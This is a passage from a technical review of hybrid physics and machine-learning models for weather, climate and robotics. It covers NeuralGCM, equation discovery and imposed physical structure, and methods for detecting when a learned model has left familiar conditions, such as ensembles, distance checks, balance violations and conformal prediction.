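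NeuralGCM applies the same network to every column of the atmosphere. Its coarsest version has about 8,000 columns, so each global weather map provides about 8,000 training examples. A weather pattern unlike any in the record may still consist of columns that resemble recorded ones, perhaps from other places. Kochkov and colleagues therefore expected NeuralGCM to generalise better than a network that processes the whole map at once.

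Earlier hybrids usually trained the network separately and then inserted it into the solver, which could make the simulation drift or become unstable. NeuralGCM's solver is differentiable, which means a program can calculate how a small change in any of the network's internal numbers would affect a forecast days later. Kochkov and colleagues could therefore train the network while it ran inside the solver. They started with 6-hour forecasts and gradually lengthened them to up to 5 days, or hundreds of solver steps.

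One test of generalisation compared forecasts for 2018 to 2022 from NeuralGCM and GraphCast, both trained on data up to 2017. GraphCast's errors tended to increase with distance from the training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. This fits the NeuralGCM researchers' expectation about columns, but the two models differ in many other ways, and five years is a mild test. NeuralGCM also reproduced the balance between wind and pressure in the middle latitudes better than GraphCast did, although ECMWF's physical model was slightly better than both.

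The equations in NeuralGCM's solver apply to any state of the atmosphere, but they don't prevent the network from adding too much heat or moisture to a column. Only 22 of 37 NeuralGCM simulations ran for 40 years without becoming unstable, and Rucker and colleagues had to hold the global average surface pressure fixed to keep the model stable. NeuralGCM has no input for greenhouse gases, because the network learned the effects of radiation from data instead of calculating them, so a user can warm the sea but can't raise carbon dioxide directly. Kochkov and colleagues got an implausible response when they made the sea 4 degrees warmer, although *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports that a version with built-in randomness responded to warming broadly as physical models do.

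A differentiable solver also allows training on measurements of a single process. In *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026) trained a version of their model directly on satellite measurements of rainfall. This version simulated rainfall substantially better than existing climate models and forecast it better than ECMWF's ensemble.

The developers of CliMA divide the work differently, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* explains. They learn the behaviour of snow from data, because today's snow, from low valleys to the poles, plausibly covers the conditions of a warmer world. Written equations still ensure that the snow model conserves water and energy. They keep the physical equations for radiation, because the historical record can't be used to separate the effect of carbon dioxide on clouds from the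 effect of warming. They therefore choose what to learn based on whether existing data cover the conditions in which people will use the model.

### Replacing the network with a formula

A designer can also train a network, search for a formula that reproduces what it learned, and then discard the network. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) developed an influential version of this method in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. They used graph networks, in which one function calculates a "message" for each pair of objects and another turns the sum of an object's messages into a prediction. A penalty during training reduced how much each message contained. A search program then combined arithmetic operations into candidate formulas for each function, favouring simple and accurate ones. The researchers then refitted the formula's constants to the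 original data.

Splitting the network into parts makes the search for formulas feasible. If each of two functions has a billion candidate formulas, there are a billion billion combinations to search together, but only two billion formulas to search separately.

The first tests used simulated particles with known force laws. For springs and gravity, the messages in networks trained with one such penalty matched the true forces almost perfectly. For electric charges they hardly matched, but limiting each message to two or three numbers fixed this. The search recovered many, but not all, of the correct laws.

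They then tried a problem with no known formula. In a simulation of the universe, they predicted the density of matter around each of 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos, from the masses and positions of nearby halos. To test extrapolation, they withheld the 20 per cent of halos where the density was more than twice the average. The table gives the average errors.

| Model | Halos in the training range | Denser halos, withheld |
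|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network within the training range but much more accurate outside it. Some of what the network had learned evidently applied only to the training halos, and the simpler formula left it out. The search also found the same form of equation whether or not the data included the densest halos.

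The new formula had an error of 0.088 with all the halos included, compared with 0.121 for one designed by hand. The result shows that a formula can extrapolate better than a network, but Cranmer and colleagues didn't report how the hand-designed formula did on the withheld halos, so it's unknown whether the new formula extrapolates better than that one. The test also used a single moment in one simulation and didn't involve predicting motion.

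Researchers have since used equation discovery in full climate models. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* reports that a discovered parameterisation in the ICON-A atmosphere model improved agreement with observations of the process it represents, but only after researchers retuned it together with the existing parameterisations. A formula that is accurate in isolation may not suit a model whose other constants offset the old formula's errors.

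Formulas are also sensitive to noise. In the October 2026 study of imposed structure, a search that started with the right list of terms recovered every coefficient to within 0.07 per cent from perfect data. With 5 per cent noise, the error rose to 94 per cent when the search estimated rates of change directly, and to 10 per cent when it relied less on those estimates. A search also can't extract a consistent law from a network that hasn't learned one, which may be why Vafa and colleagues got a different force law from each sample of solar systems.

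### Imposing the form and learning the rest

*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* tests how much general physics a designer must supply for a network to learn the rest. The models simulate three systems: charged particles exchanging energy with electromagnetic waves in a ring-shaped cavity, particles and fields on a two-dimensional grid, and shallow water. All use the same general form:

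rate of change = energy-conserving motion − friction + known outside driving.

The researchers specify how the slopes of the energy produce motion, where friction acts, and how parameters such as charge or gravity enter the equations. The networks learn the energy function, the strength of friction, and how the parts of the system affect one another. Each network has only about 9,000 adjustable numbers and trains on recordings of 500 steps, or 200 for the fluid. Control models of similar size lack some or all of this built-in structure.

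The first of four tests was whether a model could detect energy loss from data. A single model trained on cavities with and without friction estimated friction rates of 0.481 and 0.000012, when the true values were 0.5 and 0. Without a friction term, the model missed the decay almost entirely. When the researchers allowed the rate to be negative, three of five models of the frictionless cavity learned a slightly negative rate and so steadily created energy. Requiring the rate to be zero or higher prevents this error, but it also stops the friction term from representing a system that really does gain energy in that way.

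The second test changed physical parameters to values absent from training. By the researchers' criterion, a model can handle a new value if it has the right formula for how the parameter enters the equations and if what it has learned is accurate for the states that follow. For example, gravity multiplies one part of the shallow-water equations. After training at a gravity of 1.0, the model was as accurate at 1.5 as at 1.0, while a control without this formula failed. Reversing the particles' charge should reverse their rotation, but the controls usually still predicted the direction from training.

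The third test was stability over 50,000 steps, which is 100 times the length of the training recordings, or 250 times for the fluid. The table gives the number of trained models that passed. The partial control keeps most of the structure but learns the particles' effect on the field separately from the field's effect on the particles.

| Test | Full structure | Partial control | No structure |
|---|---|---|---|
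| Reversed charge, cavity | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Reversed charge, grid | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Bounded for 50,000 steps, cavity | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

An early version of the cavity model conserved energy, but every long rollout still diverged because the learned energy levelled off away from the training data. Suppose, similarly, that a model learns the shape of a bowl from recordings of a marble rolling in it. The bowl's true height is x²/2, where x is the distance from the centre in metres, but the recordings stop at 1 metre, and beyond that the learned sides level off at 0.8. A knock that raises the marble's energy to 1, in the same units, sends it onto the flat part, where it rolls away for ever at constant energy.

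A constraint on the shape of the energy function solves this problem. If the designer requires the bowl to be x²/2 plus a learned correction no larger than 0.1, a marble with an energy of 1 can't get further than 1.48 metres from the centre, compared with a true limit of 1.41. All five cavity models stayed bounded with this kind of constraint. The partial control had the same constraint, but mismatches between its two learned effects kept adding energy. A bounded model can still be inaccurate. In the worst episodes, the full model's energy was off by 5 to 12 per cent, above the researchers' error limit of 5 per cent.

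In the fourth test, the researchers disturbed the system partway through a rollout. The models handled a sudden change in the particles' velocity well. They did worse when the researchers altered the field in a way the system would not normally produce, and the error rose to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

The researchers also predicted where the models would fail. They changed the width of the particles and the exponent in the law for water pressure, without giving the models formulas for how either affects the motion. Changing the width raised the error to 111 times its usual level in the cavity but only sevenfold on the grid, below the tenfold threshold they had set. Changing the exponent raised the error to about a billion times its usual level, a figure that is so large mainly because the usual error was almost zero. Models that had the missing information succeeded in all three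 cases.

The study calls these failures "refusals", but the model still produces a prediction, and the user cannot tell from the prediction that it is wrong.

An unsuitable form can also make a model worse than a network with no imposed structure. In a simple oscillator, the structured model was 42 times more accurate than a generic network when its assumed energy function was right. When the researchers made the true energy rise much more steeply, it became 213 times less accurate. They suggest always fitting a generic network as well, because if it fits better, the imposed form may be wrong. However, this check missed small departures from the assumed form, and it can also give a false alarm when the structured model has trained badly.

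All these results come from simulations, and the researchers already knew the equations when they chose the form of the learned models. The original simulators would predict the changed systems correctly, so the study shows that built-in physical structure helps learned models but doesn't show that the hybrids beat physical models.

### More structure or more data

Data recorded at one value of a parameter can't determine what happens at another without assumptions about how the parameter enters the equations, and using a larger network doesn't change this. In the October 2026 study, the researchers trained four families of unstructured networks with between 10,000 and 100 million parameters. They found none that predicted familiar conditions well and also responded reliably to a reversed charge. They call the result inconclusive because only one network was accurate enough in familiar conditions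 for the test to be meaningful.

Structure mattered less when the models were tested on new mixtures of familiar charges. On the grid, the partial control predicted the direction of rotation correctly in 90 per cent of these cases, compared with 98 per cent for the full model and 47 per cent for the network without structure. Treating each particle separately was enough to handle these mixtures, but only the full model could extrapolate to a reversed charge.

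The strongest case for improving the training data comes from climate modelling. Clark and colleagues trained a network on simulations that varied carbon dioxide and sea temperature independently, and it learned to separate their effects. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, the network used about 25 per cent fewer training samples than either of two earlier ones, so the improvement came from the variety of the data rather than the amount.

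Even this approach needs a little structure. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* argues that each influence on the climate must enter a model as an input that users can change independently. Including carbon dioxide as an input, for example, builds in the assumption that it matters, but the network still has to learn how. The network can learn a complicated effect that nobody has written down, but its predictions are well supported only within the range of the training data. A correct written formula can go beyond that range.

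The two approaches therefore suit different problems. A robotics team can record a gripper on many surfaces, so it may not need an equation for friction. Nobody can vary the planet's carbon dioxide at will, so training data from such experiments must come from a physical simulator and will contain the simulator's errors.

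## Detecting that a model has left familiar conditions

Developers can't anticipate every condition their model will meet, so users need some warning before it fails. Users can check whether several models' predictions differ, whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the prediction violates known physics, and whether errors grow as observations arrive. Good average scores don't provide this warning. The networks trained without strong cyclones scored as well as the others on everyday weather, but they forecast Category 5 storms as moderate ones.

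### Disagreement within an ensemble

To measure disagreement, developers train several networks that differ in their random starting weights or in the sample of data each one receives. All of them then predict the outcome of the same action in the same state. If M networks make predictions f₁ to f_M, with average μ, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the uncertainty as

u = (1/M) Σ ‖fₘ − μ‖².

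The standard deviation of the networks' predictions, which is the square root of the variance, is also a common measure. The predictions agree where training data are plentiful, because every network has to fit the same data, but they may differ elsewhere.

In some systems, disagreement between networks works well as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) describes networks that correct a gyroscope's readings. The networks disagreed more as an artificial disturbance grew stronger, and their levels of disagreement in normal and disturbed conditions barely overlapped.

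But networks can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose five ReLU networks learn the ball's drag from speeds up to 2 metres per second, and predict decelerations of 2.6, 2.7, 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0 at 20 metres per second. Their standard deviation is 0.14, but the true value is 6, so their average is off by 3.2, about 23 times the standard deviation. All five lack data above 2 metres per second and extrapolate in roughly a straight line. Disagreement measures the effect of random differences between the networks, so it can't reveal an error they all share.

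Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that, outside the training distribution, disagreement among the networks in an ensemble often levelled off or even fell as the errors grew. Their paper, *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, tested networks that predict the energies of carbon atoms and the forces on them. They built ensembles of 100 networks in four ways: resampling the data, changing the starting weights, switching off random parts of a network, and saving one network at different stages of training.

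Actions can also take a model outside its training distribution. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) used five networks to predict a simulated robot's movements and measured the rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and their error. This correlation is 1 if more disagreement always means a larger error, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. It was 0.68 when a trained policy chose the actions and 0.03 when the actions were random. Disagreement therefore gave almost no warning of errors for the kind of unusual action a planner might try.

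In long rollouts, disagreement can fall because the model's predictions drift back to familiar states. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied models from the Dreamer family, which predict a compressed internal state instead of an image. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to its usual level, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The models also overestimated rewards, perhaps because the familiar states came mostly from successful behaviour.

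### Reducing the reward for uncertain plans

A planner can use uncertainty to avoid plans that the model may be overrating. It replaces the predicted reward r with

adjusted reward = r − λu,

where u is the uncertainty and λ sets how cautious the planner is. *MOPO* (2020), which introduced this method for learning from recorded data, proves that the resulting policy does nearly as well as the best policy that keeps to low-uncertainty states and actions. The proof requires u to be a valid bound on the model's error.

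Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted reward of 5.3 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while an unusual plan has a predicted reward of 6 and an uncertainty of 2. The planner subtracts λ times the uncertainty from each predicted reward. With λ at 1, the adjusted rewards are 5.2 and 4, so it chooses the familiar plan. If both uncertainties were ten times too small, the adjusted rewards would be 5.29 and 5.8, and it would choose the unusual plan. Raising λ to 10 would correct this. But if the networks shared a mistake about the unusual plan, and its uncertainty was also estimated at 0.1, both plans would lose the same amount and the planner would choose the unusual plan whatever the value of λ.

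*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used such a penalty to train policies for real robots from recorded data. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested that model's uncertainty on recordings of a four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, but the disagreement was far too small. Only 4.6 per cent of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68 per cent expected if the disagreement were the right size.

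The design of the ensemble explains part of the shortfall. Its five members share 89 per cent of their parameters. At every step, the program also feeds their average prediction back to all five, which stops their predictions from diverging. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of true values within one standard deviation rose to 33 per cent.

The required correction also grew with the length of the rollout, because disagreement was about 7 times too small after one step and 31 times too small over 100 steps. No single λ can correct both. The robot walked with one gait on flat ground, and the recordings may have included the model's own training data, so this was a test in familiar conditions. Singh didn't train a policy, so it's unclear how much the error in scale would harm one.

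### Distance from the training data

A distance check compares each new input with the training inputs. The simplest version records the lowest and highest training value of each variable and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range, but it misses unfamiliar combinations of familiar values. A more sensitive version adds up the input's similarity to selected training examples, which falls towards zero with distance, and raises an alarm when the total is lower than for any training example.

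*Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (Sanford, Clark and colleagues, 2022) tested both versions in a coarse physical climate model. A network corrects the temperature, humidity and wind in each column of air to bring the model's results closer to those of a finer simulation. When the check flagged a column, the program switched off the correction there and relied on the physical model alone. The table gives the error in average temperature in the lower atmosphere over a year.

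| Version | Columns without correction (%) | Temperature error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model alone | 100 | 2.09 |
| Correction always on | 0 | 2.43, crashed after 38 days |
| Range check on temperature | 36 | 5.15 |
| Similarity check on temperature | 40 | 1.58 |
| Similarity check on temperature and humidity | 51 | 1.53 |

The range check prevented the crash but gave an error more than twice that of the physical model alone. The best version switched off the correction in half of the columns. But false alarms can increase the error. A simpler correction that left out the wind ran for the whole year without any check, with an error of 1.86 degrees. Adding a similarity check raised the error to 1.97 degrees.

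Distance may be a poor guide to the size of an error. Vakalis compared it with disagreement in two other kinds of world model. Disagreement had rank correlations with error of 0.78 and 0.42, while distance had 0.52 and 0.14. Adding distance to disagreement slightly improved the ranking for the networks on which Vakalis developed the combined score, but slightly worsened it for the two other kinds of model. A distance check also can't detect a changed physical law when the inputs stay the same, as when a familiar throw is repeated on the Moon.

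### Violation of a known balance

If the true outcome must satisfy a known equation, a program can substitute the prediction into the equation and measure how far the two sides differ. This check needs no observations of the outcome. Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, applied such a check to networks that predict steady airflow around wings. Across three types of network, the rank correlation between this difference and the true error ranged from 0.40 to 0.85. The weakest correlation fell to 0.31 when the wing was at angles outside the training range.

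A prediction can satisfy the equations and still be wrong. The check by Jabbary and Ghanavati tests the equations for airflow but not the requirement that air stop at the wing's surface. A uniform flow, as if the wing weren't there, therefore passes with zero violation. The reference solution has a nonzero violation because the program checks it on a coarse grid. *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives guaranteed limits on the size of the violation, but not on the prediction's error.

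A balance check may also fail to distinguish a good forecast from a bad one. The storm networks broke the balance between wind and pressure about equally badly whether or not their training data included strong storms.

In a rollout, errors build up, so the violation at a single step can be misleading. Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), in *ANCHOR*, therefore use a running average:

new average = a × current violation + (1 − a) × previous average.

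The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and the violation is measured relative to the size of the solution. In one simulated flow, the network was run beyond the period covered by its training data. This average had a correlation of 0.997 with the true error over time, compared with 0.744 for the raw violation at each step.

### Errors against incoming observations

The most direct check is to predict the next observation, wait for it and record the error. A running average of these errors can separate a lasting change from noise. Suppose a robot's model is usually off by 1 centimetre, but on a slippery floor the error rises to 3. If an alarm sounds when the average reaches 2 centimetres, it takes seven steps when the newest error has a weight of 0.1 in the average, and one step when the weight is 0.5. The higher weight also makes the alarm more likely to react to a single bad measurement.

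This check can reveal that a law has changed even if nobody knows the new one. The model's errors would be obvious after a few throws on the Moon. But the warning comes only after the model has started to fail, which may be too late for a robot carrying something fragile, and the check can't help with a climate projection for 2100. It also covers only the actions the robot has taken.

Observations can improve predictions even without retraining. Berger and colleagues' models made large errors after an unfamiliar start. These errors shrank when the models received a new image at each step, but kept building up without the images.

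### When a guaranteed interval loses its guarantee

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a guaranteed chance of containing the true value. Suppose a model has made forecasts for 99 past cases that were not used in training, and the 90th smallest error is 3 degrees. The interval is the new forecast plus or minus 3 degrees. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, the chance that it is no larger than 3 degrees is at least 90 per cent. The guarantee holds for any model, even a bad one, but only if the new and past cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

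A prediction interval calibrated on one mix of conditions becomes less reliable when harder cases grow more common, as *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains. Suppose the interval contains the true value on 95 per cent of calm days and 70 per cent of stormy ones. Its overall coverage is 90 per cent when a fifth of days are stormy, but falls to 75 per cent when four fifths are.

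Reweighting can restore the guarantee when only the mix of inputs has changed. In this example, each past error from a stormy day would get a weight of 4, because stormy days are now four times as common, and each error from a calm day would get a weight of ¼. *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026) applies this method to simulated physical systems. The method requires that the same input still lead to the same range of outcomes and that the past data include the new conditions, so it can't help if those data contain no stormy days.

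If conditions drift gradually, a forecaster can give recent errors more weight. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) notes that the guarantee is then approximate and depends on how much conditions drift. A forecaster can also use adaptive conformal inference, which *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) lists among the methods that don't need exchangeability. This method widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. These adjustments keep the long-run share of misses near the target, but a run of misses can still occur just after a sudden change.

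Intervals sometimes remain reliable when conditions change, even without these repairs. Jabbary and Ghanavati set their intervals to contain 90 per cent of true values on familiar airflows. On unfamiliar airflows, the intervals contained 90 to 94 per cent, because the networks' estimated uncertainty rose along with the error. Jabbary and Ghanavati stress that they observed this but can't guarantee it.

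### The same checks on physical models

A physical simulator satisfies its own equations whether or not those equations are right. If a ball simulator leaves out air resistance, it conserves energy but overestimates every long throw, so an energy-balance check based on the same equations finds no error. Ensemble runs from one simulator share the same formulas, so they can all be wrong in the same way. ECMWF's physical ensemble was overconfident about the heat records of 2022. Comparison with observations works for both learned and physical models. Measuring how far current inputs are from the tuning data can also show when a parameterisation is being used outside the conditions it was tuned for.

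*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compares five physical climate models with five learned or hybrid ones from AIMIP. All the models received observed sea temperatures for 1979 to 2014. The paper separates the variation between runs of the same model from the variation between models. The table gives the variances for monthly land temperature, in degrees squared, including those from a test with the sea 2 degrees warmer.

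| Source of variation | Physical | Learned or hybrid | Learned or hybrid, warmer sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between runs of the same model | 2.84 | 2.37 | 2.60 |
| Between models | 2.18 | 0.73 | 1.42 |

The learned models were all trained on ERA5, which is probably why they agreed with one another much more than the physical models did. They also produced milder extremes, and their threshold for the hottest 1 per cent of land temperatures was more than a degree lower than in the physical ensemble.

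Landsberg and colleagues then compared both ensembles with the range of conditions in ERA5. The learned ensemble's range was too narrow for temperature, while the physical ensemble's was too wide and further from the correct range overall. The physical models also had larger average biases. The learned ensemble was therefore somewhat overconfident and the physical one underconfident, although the learned models had the advantage of training on the same ERA5 data. This test compares only overall ranges, so it doesn't show whether an ensemble's spread grows when a particular prediction is wrong.

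With the warmer sea, disagreement between the learned models roughly doubled, which is a useful warning because several of them gave implausible land temperatures. But the estimate ranged from 0.78 to 1.70 when the researchers resampled the data and left out one model at a time, so much of the increase may come from a single model. The learned models also still disagreed less about the warmer world than the physical models did about the recent past, so anyone who judged reliability by agreement would trust the wrong projections.

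### What to do after a warning

Falling back on a physical model makes sense if it is more reliable in the new conditions and fast enough to use. Roy and colleagues let a network simulate a system until the running average crossed a threshold, then switched to a numerical solver for a fixed number of steps. This kept the error bounded in six kinds of simulated system. For the system that needed the most computation, a two-dimensional fluid flow, the combination took about 820 seconds, compared with 1,480 for the solver alone and less than one for the network alone. For the system that needed the least, the combination took longer than the solver alone.

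The correct answers in these tests came from the same kind of solver, so switching to it was bound to help. In real use, the physical model has errors of its own. All six systems were also dissipative, meaning that disturbances tend to die away. Roy and colleagues didn't test chaotic systems such as the weather, where a solver that takes over from a wrong state may continue to drift.

Adapting the learned model is more attractive when no good physical model exists and new data arrive quickly. The robots that Levy and colleagues tested, including the one that slipped on Teflon, clearly improved after at most half an hour of real data. But adaptation can also make a model worse in conditions it already handled, as happened when Göring and colleagues continued training networks on data from only one basin. Mixing old data with the new and retesting the model in familiar conditions would help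 prevent this.

When neither model is trustworthy and there is no time to collect data, the only option left is to decline to predict. Jabbary and Ghanavati rejected the 10 per cent of airflow predictions that looked least reliable, based on both the physical check and the disagreement between five networks. The average error of the rest fell from 0.40 to 0.35 per cent, which was 91 per cent of the improvement possible if they had known the true errors. The physical check alone achieved 67 per cent and took about a millisecond per case, while running five networks took about ten seconds. An engineer designing a wing can send the rejected cases to a full simulation, but a robot in the middle of a task needs a safe way to stop, and a flood agency still has to decide whether to warn people.
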